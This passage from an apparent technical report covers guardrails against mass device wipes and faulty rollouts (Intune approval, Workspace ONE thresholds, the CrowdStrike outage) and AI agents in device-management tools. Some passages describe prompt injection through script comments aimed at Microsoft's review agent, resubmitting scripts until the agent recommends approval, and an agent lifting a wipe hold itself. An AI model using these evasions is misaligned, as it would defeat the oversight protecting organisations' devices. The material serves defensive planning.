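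Requiring approval for role changes can also stop administrators from completing the setup that approval depends on. The approver group must have an Intune role assignment, or Intune periodically removes its members. Once a policy protects roles, adding a missing assignment requires approval, and there may be no working approver left to give it. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy on roles, wait three to five minutes, make the assignment and create the policy again. In the meantime, role changes don't need a second administrator's approval. Microsoft doesn't say in these instructions whether deleting the policy needs approval, although it lists managing access policies among the protected changes.

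Microsoft recommends avoiding the problem by setting up and checking all other access policies before the one on roles. This is hard to reconcile with its March guidance, which listed role changes among the first things to protect. An organisation can follow both by confirming that its approvers can handle a test wipe and protecting roles soon afterwards. Leaving roles unprotected for long would be risky because an attacker could use them to gain further permissions.

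### Bulk wipes and what the approver sees

Microsoft's documentation of Multi Admin Approval doesn't specify whether a bulk wipe creates one request or a separate request for each device. Other evidence suggests that Intune holds bulk wipes for approval but doesn't establish how many requests they create. *How to Set Up Multi Admin Approval for Three New Device Actions* notes that a policy covers wipes of single or multiple devices, whether they come from the console or through Graph. sccmrookie's blog post *Intune Multi Admin Approval* (2026) claims that Intune holds "the entire batch", but the post doesn't demonstrate this and lists bulk operations through Graph as a possible bypass.

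The number of approval requests a batch creates affects how well approval works. If the whole batch creates one request, a single approval could release up to 100 wipes. The approver would need to see the full list of devices, because one wrong laptop among 99 correct ones is easy to miss. If each device has its own request, the approver can reject only the wrong laptop but may have to open 100 requests.

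Wipes sent through Graph probably create a separate request for each device, since each call covers one device and Intune issues an approval code for each call it holds. An agent that tries to wipe 5,000 devices should leave 5,000 requests in the queue. A careful approver who saw a queue that long would stop and ask what had gone wrong. But an approver who routinely accepts a few hundred wipes when a school replaces its laptops might not notice a few dozen extra ones, and research on approval prompts gives reason to worry that people approve out of habit.

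The approver also needs enough detail to judge a single wipe. According to Microsoft, the list of requests shows who submitted each one, when, and for what type of operation. Opening a request shows the justification and further information about the change. Plentics reports that a request for an app update shows a detailed list of what will change. For a wipe, the approver needs to know which device Intune will erase, who uses it, and whether the command keeps the user's data or overwrites the disk. Neither Microsoft's documentation nor petervanderwoude.nl's written steps specify whether the approver sees these details.

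An organisation can use a few spare laptops to test whether an approver can tell wipe requests apart. It could request wipes of two similar models with different options and ask the approver to identify each request without the requester's help, then repeat the test with a batch from the console and a series of calls through Graph. If the approver can't identify the devices, requesters should put the serial number, the user's name and the ticket number in the justification, and approvers should check these against the device's record before accepting.

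## Limits on how many devices one command can reach

An approver can accept a list of wipes without noticing that it is far too long. With a volume limit, the device-management software counts the targets and stops at a number the organisation chose beforehand, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Some products count wipes over a period of minutes, while others cap the size of a single command or stop certain roles from selecting several devices at once. These limits suit wipes, which an organisation rarely needs in large numbers, but work poorly for security updates, which must eventually reach every computer. For updates, organisations use a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small group of devices first and spreads only if they keep working properly.

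### The hold on wipes in Workspace ONE

In Workspace ONE, an Omnissa device-management product formerly sold by VMware, an administrator can set a wipe threshold as a number of devices within a number of minutes. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) gives the example of more than 10 devices within 20 minutes.

Workspace ONE carries out each wipe and marks it "Processed" in a log until the count passes the threshold. It then holds further wipes and emails the administrators whose addresses the organisation has entered. One of them opens the log, which shows the devices and the reason for each wipe, and approves or rejects the held commands. Devices never receive rejected wipes. Selecting "Unlock System" resets the count to zero, and wipes go through again until the count next passes the threshold.

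Three actions count towards the threshold: device wipes, enterprise wipes and deletions. An enterprise wipe, like retiring a device in Intune, removes only the organisation's data and management. Deleting a device performs an enterprise wipe and removes its record from the console. Omnissa calls deletion the least recoverable of the three. An older VMware page mentions only wipes, so deletion seems to be a later addition. An organisation on an older version should check whether deletions count, because if they don't, someone could remove company data from thousands of phones by deleting them.

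The threshold also catches wipes that no administrator ordered directly. Workspace ONE can automatically wipe devices that break a compliance rule, so one badly edited rule could wipe a whole department's phones. VMware's *Protect your devices from the App Removal Commands* describes a separate threshold for apps, which the software may remove from many devices after an administrator edits a group. An AI agent tidying up group memberships could easily cause such removals without issuing a remove command. Ivanti, a competitor, has a threshold for wiping and retiring devices that covers policy changes as well as direct commands, according to its *New features summary*.

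Omnissa doesn't publish a default threshold, so an organisation shouldn't assume that its console already holds wipes after ten devices. Omnissa also doesn't say whether wipes sent through the API count towards the threshold, which matters most for agents. Administrators informally advise raising the limits before deleting many devices through the API, because the request will otherwise fail. This suggests that the limits apply to API requests, but an organisation should confirm it in a test environment by setting a threshold of two and sending wipes through the API to a few spare devices.

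A limit in the software that sends the commands is not enough. The security company Axonius sells a tool that can send commands to Workspace ONE, and the company's *Omnissa Workspace ONE (Airwatch)* describes an optional cap on the tool's requests per minute. If the administrator leaves the field empty, there is no cap, and even a low cap would restrict only that tool.

### What ten devices in twenty minutes allows

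The Stryker attacker reportedly erased more than 400 devices a minute. At that rate, a threshold of ten wipes would have triggered in less than two seconds, and Workspace ONE would have held the rest of the nearly 80,000 wipes for review. This assumes the attacker could not lift the hold.

An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just within it. At ten wipes every 20 minutes, or 720 a day, wiping 80,000 devices would take about 111 days instead of three hours. In general, a threshold of *N* devices in *W* minutes allows *N* × 1,440 ÷ *W* wipes a day without a hold.

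At a company the size of Stryker, employees would have plenty of time in 111 days to notice that their laptops were being wiped. But at the same pace, a firm with 500 laptops would lose all of them in under 17 hours. Workspace ONE would not send its warning email, because the count never passes the threshold.

The organisation can lower the daily total by allowing fewer devices per period or setting a longer period, but either change interrupts more legitimate work. The figures below are calculated from the formula. The last column shows what would happen if a school reset 500 tablets at once.

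| Threshold | Most wipes a day without a hold | Time to wipe 80,000 devices | Reset of 500 tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 20 minutes | 720 | 111 days | About 490 held |
| 100 in 20 minutes | 7,200 | 11 days | About 400 held |
| 500 in 20 minutes | 36,000 | 2.2 days | None held |
| 10 in 24 hours | 10 | 22 years | About 490 held |

Catching both a sudden burst of wipes and a slow series takes two limits, one over a short period and one over a long period. Omnissa describes only one limit, so an organisation that wants both would need a second check elsewhere, such as an alert when the day's wipes pass a certain total. The same reasoning applies to cumulative budgets for AI agents.

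These figures also depend on how the software counts, which Omnissa doesn't specify. If it uses fixed 20-minute blocks, someone could wipe ten devices just before a block ends and ten more just after, though the daily total would stay the same.

### The cost of holding legitimate wipes

The school with 500 tablets can spread its reset over nearly 17 hours to stay within the threshold. It could also raise the threshold to 500 for the afternoon, but Omnissa allows changes to this setting only at the top levels of an organisation's hierarchy, so the higher threshold would also apply to the teachers' laptops. Someone would then have to remember to lower it again.

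Approving the held wipes is safer, because an administrator can first compare the log with the school's list of tablets and reject any device that isn't on it. This takes time, since Omnissa's instructions have the administrator select each device before approving. But a teacher's laptop added to the batch by mistake would probably not be wiped, unless it was among the first ten.

Some administrators find such limits irritating. On a Workspace ONE user forum, BrianPitt asked in *Bulk Device WIpe* for a way to wipe around 70 devices at once because he did not want to work through them in small groups. Another user, Adam, had reached the wipe threshold and could approve the waiting wipes but could not find the option to unlock the system. This may be because Omnissa permits unlocking only at the top levels of the hierarchy. An organisation should find out in advance who can unlock the system.

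The hold can also delay an urgent wipe. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and requests 200 wipes at three in the morning. Workspace ONE puts most of them on hold, but if a technician then tries to erase a stolen phone, that wipe goes on hold too. If an administrator is on duty, they can approve the stolen phone's wipe and leave the others on hold.

All this gives administrators a reason to set the threshold so high that it never interferes. Starting from the organisation's own log would be better. If the busiest ordinary 20 minutes in the past year included six wipes, a threshold of ten would rarely get in the way, and staff could plan for the few large resets.

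### Who can lift the hold

Omnissa does not require a second person to release held wipes. By default, three administrator roles can open the wipe log. An attacker with one of those accounts might approve the held wipes or, with enough permissions, raise the threshold before starting. The control is therefore weaker than Intune's second-person approval against a compromised administrator, but better at catching accidents that nobody thought to submit for approval.

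*How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, from the technology reseller WWT, argues for an alert whenever someone changes or disables wipe protection, because switching it off removes the one forced pause in a mass wipe. WWT suggests sending the alert immediately to a chat channel or ticketing system, which is sensible and easy to follow. But WWT also credits wipe protection with features that Omnissa doesn't describe, such as refusing to wipe recently enrolled devices, so its claim that Workspace ONE would have greatly reduced the damage at Stryker warrants some caution.

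An AI agent that can send wipes should not have permission to approve them or to unlock the system. Otherwise it may lift the hold itself to finish its task. An organisation can enforce this through the agent's role, since Workspace ONE has a separate permission for access to the wipe log.

### Caps on one command and on one role

Workspace ONE also has a separate maximum for each type of bulk command. VMware lists 19 types in an older version, including locking devices, restarting them, requesting their locations and sending custom commands. The cap on location requests is useful for agents that only read data, because it limits how many employees an agent can locate with one command.

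These maximums apply to each command separately, so if the cap on locks is 50, an agent can still lock 5,000 phones by sending 100 commands. The threshold would catch repeated wipes, but it doesn't count locks or location requests.

A newer safeguard addresses mistakes in the selection itself. Releasebot's *Omnissa Release Notes* (2026) records that version 2610 requires administrators to review bulk wipes, deletions and some other actions on a second screen before they take effect. The screen compares the number of devices selected with the number the software has computed. If a technician meant to choose 40 laptops and the computed figure is 4,000, the mistake is easy to notice. The screen is less certain to help agents, because software that uses the programming interface doesn't normally go through the console's screens.

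Hexnode, another device-management company, lets an organisation block multi-device actions altogether for some roles. *Bulk Actions, Now With Guardrails* (Lora, 2026) introduces a permission called "Execute actions on multiple devices", which the organisation can turn off when it creates or edits a role. The console then greys out the Actions button when a technician with that role selects more than one device. The technician can still open any single device and wipe or lock it.

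This suits a help desk, where staff usually deal with one caller and one device at a time. It prevents accidents where someone ticks "select all" and then forgets. The organisation also doesn't have to choose a number. A school could give the permission only to the one administrator who runs the yearly reset.

The permission restricts an AI agent less than its name suggests. Lora describes only a button in the console and doesn't mention the programming interface. Even if Hexnode enforces the rule in the programming interface, an agent could still work through a fleet one device at a time, so the organisation would also need to limit how often the agent can repeat a command.

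### Emory University reformats its own computers

Two of the best-known failures in fleet management were not caused by an attacker or an AI agent. On 14 May 2014, Emory University in Atlanta accidentally sent a Windows 7 installation to all its Windows machines, including servers. According to Emory's notice, quoted at length in Softpedia's *US University Accidentally Formats All Windows PCs Including Its Own Server*, the installation began by repartitioning and reformatting the disk. Staff switched off the server that was sending it as soon as they discovered the accident, but that server had already reformatted itself.

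Switching the server off earlier might not have helped much. Emory University used Microsoft's Configuration Manager (SCCM), in which a primary server sends instructions to other servers that carry them out. Trent (2014), in *Aggressive ConfigMgr-based Windows 7 Deployment Takes Down Emory University*, points out that these instructions had already gone out when staff shut the server down. Customers had asked Microsoft for an "all stop" button for years, but Trent considered one nearly impossible to build because the system doesn't work in real time. A limit therefore has to apply before the instructions leave the primary server.

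The accident disabled Emory's main tool for repairing computers as well as the computers themselves. Staff instead used USB sticks and an older management system called LANDesk, with what the notice described as uneven success. Emory University's *IT Briefing* (2013) shows that the university had planned to shut LANDesk down four months before the accident, so it was partly luck that staff could still use it. By Friday 16 May the main system was working again and repairs went much faster, according to Neowin's *Whoops! Emory University server sent reformat request*.

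Neowin also noted that Emory had not said how many computers were affected or what the cause was. According to the Emory University briefing, Configuration Manager's software was on 4,791 of the university's machines in October 2013, seven months before the accident, up from 1,456 in February, and more departments were about to join. The number of machines that Emory reformatted could be lower or higher, because some may have been switched off that day and others may have joined after October.

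The same briefing advertised that staff could now install a new operating system on a user's computer without sending a technician. This made the accident possible, because a technician who arrived at a working server with a Windows 7 disc would have realised that something was wrong. Trent recalls an earlier case, in August 2012, when a faulty Configuration Manager job took down an Australian bank's systems.

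Judging by Trent's account, Emory's mistake lay in the list of targets, so a trial on a few computers would not necessarily have caught it. A test on ten laptops due for Windows 7 would have reformatted them and installed Windows as intended. A maximum number of devices per deployment, or a screen showing how many machines the job would reach, would have been more likely to reveal the mistake. A staged rollout would have helped only if the first group came from the actual list of targets. That group would have included people who had not asked for a new operating system, and they would have called the help desk before the job reformatted the remaining computers.

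### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, by contrast, meant to send its update everywhere, but the update was faulty. Customers of its Falcon security software install a component called the sensor on each computer, and the company regularly sends these sensors new patterns for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent a file of patterns that made Windows computers crash.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that was defined with 21 values for the sensor to compare, when the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier pattern accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never looked for it. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

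CrowdStrike had tested this kind of pattern before using it, and several earlier releases had worked without trouble. But its automated tests put a wildcard in the 21st place, so they could not expose the fault, and the program that checked new files was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike added many tests afterward, but no set of tests covers every unforeseen fault.

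The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is an average of more than 100,000 devices a minute. The outage seriously disrupted organisations including hospitals and airlines.

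Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those already repeatedly crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. These figures include computers that never crashed, so they don't show how many of the 8.5 million were still out of action on either date.

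Within days, CrowdStrike promised in its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024) to send future files to a small subset of systems first (a canary deployment) and then widen the release in stages. By 6 August, it reported that it had updated its release system to do this. A new pattern must pass the canary test before it moves to successively larger groups, called rings. After each move, the company waits and collects data from the computers in that ring, and withdraws the pattern if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose where and when they receive such updates.

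CrowdStrike also corrected the fault itself. The sensor now checks that a value exists before reading it, tests try a specific value in every field, and the company hired two outside security firms to review its code. Those repairs prevent this crash from happening again, while the staged rollout would limit the damage from a different fault. If the first group had contained one in a thousand of the computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have gone down before CrowdStrike stopped the release, instead of about 8.5 million.

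The company could have known about the danger earlier, because its rival McAfee had made a similar mistake in 2010. A McAfee antivirus update quarantined a critical Windows file and left computers unusable. Georgia Tech's *OIT Briefs Campus on Antivirus Update Mishap* reported more than 500 affected machines on that campus, although staff had restored a good version within 45 minutes of learning about the problem.

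### Choosing the groups and the waiting time

CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't give the size of its rings or the length of its waiting periods, and both determine how many devices a faulty change reaches. Suppose an organisation changes a network setting on 50 laptops, then on another 500 after an hour, and on the remaining 4,450 an hour after that. If the setting breaks the connection within ten minutes, only 50 people lose it. If the trouble starts when a certificate is renewed three hours later, all 5,000 laptops already have the change, so the waiting period has to be longer than the fault takes to appear.

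The check between stages must also treat a laptop that doesn't report back as a possible failure. A laptop that has crashed or lost its network connection doesn't report an error, so a check that looks only for error messages could wrongly pass the first group. The check should compare the number of laptops that report back with the number that received the change, much as CrowdStrike measured its recovery by counting the sensors online.

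The main argument against staging is that it delays protection. CrowdStrike designed its pattern files to respond quickly to new attacks, and computers in the last ring wait longest for them. An organisation can shorten the wait in an emergency, but skipping the first group altogether is hard to justify, because even a ten-minute pause could have revealed a fault that crashed computers as quickly as this one did.

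Staging is a poor safeguard for wipes, because the first group loses its data even if the organisation stops there. It works best for changes that an administrator can reverse, such as settings and most app updates. An AI agent could prepare such a change and choose the devices that need it, but ordinary code should decide when to widen the rollout, because the agent may misread the results of its own change. A fixed rule, such as halting the rollout if more than two of the first 50 laptops stop checking in, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

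## AI agents inside device-management software

Microsoft now ships AI agents inside the Intune console. They read the organisation's data and propose changes, which are the two lowest permission tiers, and leave nearly all action to an administrator. WeGuard, Wenable's device-management product, has an agent called ViVi that can carry out changes itself. Both companies promise that a person stays in control, but their agents use people's permissions in different ways. One of Microsoft's agents also advises the administrator whose approval is the check on a colleague's request.

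### What Microsoft's agents do in Intune

The Change Review Agent helps an administrator decide on requests that Multi Admin Approval is holding. It covers only requests to run PowerShell scripts, which automate administrative work, on Windows devices. An administrator must start each run from the console and can't pause or stop it afterwards. According to Microsoft, the agent collects threat information from Microsoft's Defender security software, signs of risky accounts from Entra ID, and the history of similar requests from Intune. It then applies built-in rules to at most ten requests per run.

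Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* lists three recommendations the agent can make on a request: approve, reject, or "needs more info" if it couldn't fully assess the risk. Each comes with a summary of the script and the factors the agent considered. The administrator makes the decision on every request.

The agent gives no advice on wipe requests. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to add more request types over time, but its April 2026 release notes still described a public preview for Windows scripts only. CloudInfra's *Intune New Features and Release Updates*, which covers releases up to August 2026, lists no later change to the agent.

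When an organisation retires or wipes a laptop in Intune, the laptop's record in Entra ID can stay active. The Device Offboarding Agent looked for devices that administrators had retired, wiped or deleted in the previous 30 days, listed up to 10,000 of them, and proposed which to offboard. After an administrator approved, it disabled those devices' Entra records. For other steps, such as removing a device from Apple Business Manager, it only gave instructions.

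That agent never left preview. Microsoft blocked new set-ups from 30 April 2026 and scheduled the agent's removal for 1 June. In its notice, it advised customers to return to their earlier methods but gave no reason. An overview by the software reseller SoftwareOne (2026), dated 30 June, still listed four Intune agents, with device cleanup among their tasks, but it probably repeats an older list.

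The other two agents also prepare work for a person. Microsoft says the Policy Configuration Agent turns a security document or a plain-language instruction into proposed Intune settings. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent ranks the security flaws on an organisation's devices and writes the steps for fixing them.

An outside test shows why someone should read these proposals before using them. In MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot Agents in the Intune Admin Center* (2026), Ben Whitmore of Patch My PC gave the Policy Configuration Agent a government security requirement to disable Internet Explorer 11. The agent reported a 100% match, but its list of identified settings was empty. When he rewrote the requirement in plain English, the agent found two requirements and matched both to settings. An administrator who looked only at the first match rate would have believed that a usable setting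 existed.

### Running under an administrator's identity

The Change Review Agent in Microsoft Intune runs with the identity and permissions of the administrator who set it up, even when someone else starts it. Setup requires the Intune Administrator role, but using the agent requires only Intune's Read Only Operator role and some read access in Microsoft's other security products. An employee with read-only access can therefore start an agent that runs with an administrator's permissions.

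Microsoft's rules for Entra Agent ID don't offer the Intune Administrator role to agents that have their own identity, yet the Change Review Agent gets the same authority through a human administrator's account. Microsoft describes no function that would let the agent wipe a device or approve a request, so its short list of functions restricts it far more than its permissions do. If Microsoft added a function that changed devices, the agent could use it on every device that administrator manages without new permissions.

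The Device Offboarding Agent also ran with the permissions of the administrator who clicked "Set up Agent", but it required fewer permissions. An administrator with read-only roles could set it up, and the agent then had only read-only access. If an administrator responsible for all 5,000 of a company's laptops set it up, the agent had that person's access to all 5,000, even if the company wanted it only for one branch.

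Even an agent that only reads data can show people information that their own role would not let them see. Microsoft warned that the Device Offboarding Agent's suggestions might show administrators data from outside the part of the organisation they manage. Hampson (2025), who tried the agent in December 2025, noted that a Read Only Operator could run it once someone had configured it. However, users needed permission to disable devices before they could do so from within the agent.

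The borrowed permissions can also last a long time. The Change Review Agent's authorisation expires after 90 days without a run, so an organisation that runs it every month may never have to renew it. The agent also picks up any change to the administrator's account at its next run. If the administrator is promoted and gains new roles, the agent gains them too. An organisation can avoid this by setting the agent up with a dedicated account, and can then check whether the agent still runs without that account's strongest role.

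Microsoft has started to replace this arrangement. In June 2026, according to CloudInfra, the Vulnerability Remediation Agent got its own identity in Entra. An administrator must grant that identity its permissions separately, and Microsoft asks only for permissions to read apps, device configurations and security data. The agent can't run until a check confirms that those permissions are in place. Existing copies that use a person's identity stop working 90 days after the change, and customers who switch to the new identity can't switch back. The agent still doesn't support scope tags, so an organisation can't use them to restrict it to one branch's devices.

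In May 2026, Microsoft was planning a different solution for the Policy Configuration Agent, which would have its own identity but act for the signed-in user, within that user's permissions. This suits an agent that helps a technician draft settings, because the technician gains no extra access by using it. Like other delegated access, it is poorly suited to unattended work.

| Agent in Intune | Whose permissions it uses | What a person must do | Status |
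|---|---|---|---|
| Change Review | The administrator who set it up | Start it, then approve or reject each script | Public preview |
| Device Offboarding | The administrator who set it up | Start it, then approve before it disables devices | Removal set for 1 June 2026 |
| Vulnerability Remediation | Its own, read-only | Carry out the repair steps | Public preview |
| Policy Configuration | A person's; own identity acting for the signed-in user planned in May 2026 | Review the draft and create the policy | Public preview |

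The Brazilian news outlet JC reported in *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) that Microsoft had announced "dynamic permissions" in October 2026. These give an agent only the rights it needs for one task, for a limited time, instead of letting it inherit everything a user can do. Other new features can restrict an agent, require human approval or stop the agent if its behaviour starts to look risky. If a phone is lost, an agent could in principle receive permission, valid for one hour, to wipe only that phone. JC describes the feature in general terms, so an organisation would have to check whether dynamic permissions can restrict Intune's wipe command that precisely.

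### Risk tiers in WeGuard

ViVi converts a typed instruction into a device-management command. Wenable Labs' *Building ViVi* (2026) follows an instruction to block personal email apps on devices that engineering staff own themselves. The software first determines what kind of operation this is. It then looks up the engineering group in WeGuard's live records, writes the policy and checks it for conflicts with existing ones. Before anything runs, the agent assigns the operation to one of three levels of risk:

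- Low-risk operations, such as checking a device's status or producing a report, run at once.
- Medium-risk operations, such as changing a policy that doesn't concern security, need confirmation.
- High-risk operations need explicit human approval. These include wiping devices, changing security baselines (standard sets of security settings), and bulk policy changes on more than 100 devices.

WeGuard determines what ViVi may do by checking the role of the person who typed the instruction, so a help-desk technician can do the same things through ViVi as in the console. This avoids the problem with the Change Review Agent, which gets its permissions from whoever set it up. For a high-risk operation, ViVi shows the administrator the proposed action, the reasons for it, the affected devices and the expected result. The administrator can then approve, change or reject the action.

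Wenable calls human approval for destructive operations "a hard architectural constraint", but it also says the agent itself sorts operations by risk. If a language model does the sorting, it could put a dangerous change in the middle tier without triggering the approval step. A fixed rule that sent every wipe command to an approver would avoid this. Wenable may well use such a rule, but its description doesn't make this clear.

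The 100-device limit also leaves a gap. A policy change on exactly 100 devices falls below it, and Wenable doesn't explain whether WeGuard adds up repeated changes. Elsewhere in the same article, Wenable requires approval for any bulk configuration change and for any action on "production device groups", with no minimum number, so even a small change to devices in daily use would need approval. A customer should try a change on a handful of devices to find out which rule the product follows.

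ViVi sends high-risk operations through WeGuard's existing approval process, but Wenable does not specify that the approver must be someone other than the requester. If administrators can approve their own instructions, the step protects against misunderstandings but not against a stolen account.

Wenable, the vendor, reports 70% less routine device-management work, at least 15 hours a week saved on compliance reports, and 45% fewer support tickets. It doesn't give the number of customers, the period or the method of measurement. The figures measure convenience, but a customer worried about safety would want to know how often ViVi selected the wrong devices and how often an approver noticed.

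Wenable says the part of ViVi that identifies the type of operation is more than 95% accurate on real instructions. At 95%, a team that gave ViVi 200 instructions a day would see about ten misclassified. Many of those errors would be harmless, such as a report on the wrong subject, and the confirmation step should catch others. Even so, it would be risky to let ViVi run any operation that changes a device without a check.

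Some of Wenable's experience is useful even without independent measurements. ViVi launched with only policy queries, compliance reports and device status, and Wenable built tests for each new ability before adding it. The developers left audit logs and role checks out of early prototypes and found them much harder to add later. ViVi now records each instruction, its interpretation, the actions taken and the devices affected. Wenable reviews these records for actions that administrators often had to correct.

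### Wiping by chat and repairing without supervision

A technician who wipes a laptop in a console picks it from a list and confirms the choice. In a chat, the technician can type "wipe Anna's old laptop" and leave the software to work out which device that is. If the software then wiped the device immediately, the request would also serve as approval, although nobody had seen which device was selected. ViVi also accepts instructions by chat but shows the affected devices before a wipe. A buyer who sees chat-driven wipes advertised should therefore ask what happens between the typed request and the wipe command. An easy test is to enrol two spare laptops under employees with the same first name and ask the agent to wipe one.

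Unattended updates are much older than AI agents and don't need them. CloudInfra lists automatic updates for apps in Intune's Enterprise App Management among the new features of June 2026. Intune can install a new version of an app without supervision, while the Vulnerability Remediation Agent may only write instructions for a person to follow. App updates can also do harm, as the CrowdStrike crash showed, but an automatic update follows a rule that administrators can read beforehand. Microsoft warns that the agent, by contrast, may give different repair steps and device counts from one run to the next. An agent that chose repairs and installed them unattended would combine the risk of a harmful update with the risk of inconsistent output, and would need at least a staged rollout.

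Microsoft is moving towards more independent agents in its wider security products. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* describes a platform, announced in November 2026, whose agents use information from Intune and other Microsoft products to simulate attacks, investigate alerts and help repair weaknesses. Its playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the organisation has set, but security staff must approve high-impact actions. JC reports that the platform can take protective measures at machine speed while people define policies and approval thresholds.

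An organisation should decide which actions are high-impact, and so need approval, by the number of devices affected as well as the type of action. Restricting one suspicious laptop is a minor step, and waiting for approval could let an attacker continue, but restricting thousands of laptops should require approval.

### When an AI agent reviews the request

Few approvers read PowerShell easily, and a script can be hundreds of lines long. The Change Review Agent summarizes the script and gathers information from three products that approvers would otherwise have to open separately. That information may include past approvals of similar scripts or an Entra ID rating of the requester's account as risky. This could greatly help an approver at a small company who might otherwise accept a colleague's script on trust.

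Whitmore tested the agent on a script that was meant to wipe devices and included a command to delete files from the Windows system folder. The agent rated it medium risk and returned "needs more info" instead of recommending rejection. Whitmore approved the request to see whether the result would change, ran the agent again and got the same risk factors. When he showed the script to ChatGPT, it identified the script as dangerous. He concluded that the agent relies mainly on the requester's risk rating, past approvals and Defender's data, and gives little weight to what the script does.

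This was one script on a preview version in March 2026, so it doesn't establish how often the agent misses dangerous scripts. The agent also didn't recommend approval, and Microsoft tells administrators to review "needs more info" requests carefully. But if Whitmore is right about how the agent works, it is weakest when an attacker has taken over a trusted administrator's account, which is the situation Microsoft built Multi Admin Approval for. The attacker may inherit a clean record and a long history of approved scripts. Until Entra ID detects the takeover, the script itself may be the only sign that something is wrong.

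An attacker could also address the agent in a script's comments, which PowerShell ignores. The attacker could claim there that the security team had already checked the script, or instruct the agent to recommend approval. Microsoft has some defence against this. It documents an error that appears when the agent refuses a request under Microsoft's AI rules, and gives attempted prompt injection (hidden instructions to a language model) as an example. An approver who sees that error should treat the script as suspicious rather than assume that the agent has malfunctioned.

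How the agent's advice affects the second check depends on how the approver uses it. Suppose an approver working alone would catch 80% of harmful scripts and the agent would flag 70%. If their mistakes are independent and the approver rejects everything that either of them finds suspicious, only 6% get through (0.2 × 0.3). If the approver stops reading the scripts and follows the agent, 30% get through, compared with 20% without an agent. These numbers are illustrative, but this ranking holds whenever the agent catches fewer harmful scripts than a careful approver would. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because an approver who would have spotted a problem in the script may miss it after reading a misleading summary.

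In April 2026 Microsoft added an "Agent Response" column to the lists of approval requests, so an approver can see the agent's recommendation before opening the request. This makes it easier to follow the recommendation without reading the script. The column also appears on the page where administrators see their own requests. If requesters can read the recommendation there, a dishonest administrator could keep rewriting a harmful script until the agent recommends approval. The repeated submissions would be recorded, but someone would have to check the records to notice them.

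It is hard to check afterwards whether approvers merely follow the agent, because its logs record management actions and permission failures but not the details of its recommendations, and removing the agent deletes its past suggestions. Microsoft handled this better in Entra ID, where an Access Review Agent advises on whether people should keep their access to company resources. Administrators can look back at each of that agent's recommendations and the reasons for it.

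An organisation can compensate by having approvers write a sentence in the approval note about what the script does before they open the agent's suggestion, then add the agent's recommendation. After a few months, it could count how often the approver and the agent disagreed and which was right. It could also occasionally add a plainly destructive script to the queue, assigned to an empty device group so that it can't do any damage. If approvers accept it because the agent recommended approval, the organisation no longer has a second check on its scripts.

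## When fleet-safety systems escalate an alert

Haulage and delivery companies fit their vehicles with cameras and sensors that flag safety events, such as harsh braking, drowsiness or a suspected crash. The software then has to send each event to someone who can act on it, such as the driver, a manager or an emergency dispatcher. A request to wipe a device can lapse if nobody answers it, but an unanswered crash alert may need to go to someone else because the driver may be injured and waiting for help. Alerts can also lead to drivers losing their jobs, and both the European Union and California have passed laws that require a person to take part in such decisions.

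### From a camera warning to a coaching session

When a lorry driver looks at a phone on the motorway, a camera in the cab can recognise the phone and sound a warning. In the system sold by Motive, a fleet-management company, the camera does this without waiting for a server or a person, according to Work Truck. Waiting for human approval would make the warning too late to be useful, and a false warning only annoys the driver briefly. Motive's validation software then checks the event, and people review some events to remove false alarms.

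Someone then has to discuss the event with the driver, which the industry calls coaching. Lytx's *Introducing Self-Coaching* describes sending less serious events straight to the driver's phone, where the driver reviews each one, works through a few guided steps and acknowledges the behaviour. AI helps choose which events to send this way, and serious or repeated behaviour still goes to a manager.

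Lytx also lets customers set a deadline for drivers to complete a session. If a driver doesn't respond in time, the unfinished session goes to a manager. A deadline of several days is reasonable because discussing a harsh stop two days later does little harm.

Geotab (2026) argues that its cameras are accurate enough for drivers to receive coaching without a manager checking each session. Its customers can set an escalation path for repeated behaviour, and the software closes the case if the driver improves. Future Transport News' *Geotab helps reduce fleet risk* reports that another Geotab camera, the GO Focus Pro, also works without systematic human review.

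The announcements can make it hard to tell what a manager still does. Carrier Atlas reports that the AI coaching agent from Netradyne, another camera company, watches the event, decides whether it needs coaching, drafts the message and logs it. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI Agents to Automate Response*, the agent prepares each session with the driver's history and a plan for improvement, following goals that managers define. An agent that prepares sessions leaves more to the manager than one that runs them, but the article also describes the sessions as automatic. Buyers should ask whether a driver can receive a message that no manager has read.

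In May 2026, Lytx was testing its AI agents with customers, including Risk Analyst, which sorts driving events around the clock. CCJ's *Lytx unveils agentic AI features for its all-in-one platforms* (2026) quotes Lytx's technology chief, Rajesh Rudraradhya, as promising that "the system will never act unilaterally" and that people will make the final decisions. He also told customers that their staff would review only "the right events, not all of them". If the agent wrongly discards a clip of a driver falling asleep, no manager will make a decision about it. A fleet can check for such errors by having someone watch a random sample of the discarded clips each week.

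Samsara, which makes fleet cameras and tracking software, offers customers more freedom. In a sponsored article, it describes Agent Studio, where operations staff can build agents in plain English and set the agents' permissions without a developer. The person who writes an agent's instructions may therefore also decide what the agent is allowed to do. A fleet would be safer if a different administrator granted any permission to message drivers or change their records.

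| Company | What runs without a person | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Warnings in the cab; first check of each event | Reviews some events; calls the emergency services |
| Lytx | Sending overdue coaching to a manager | Coaches drivers on serious or repeated behaviour |
| Geotab | Coaching messages; closing a case when the driver improves | Handles repeat behaviour and the riskiest incidents |
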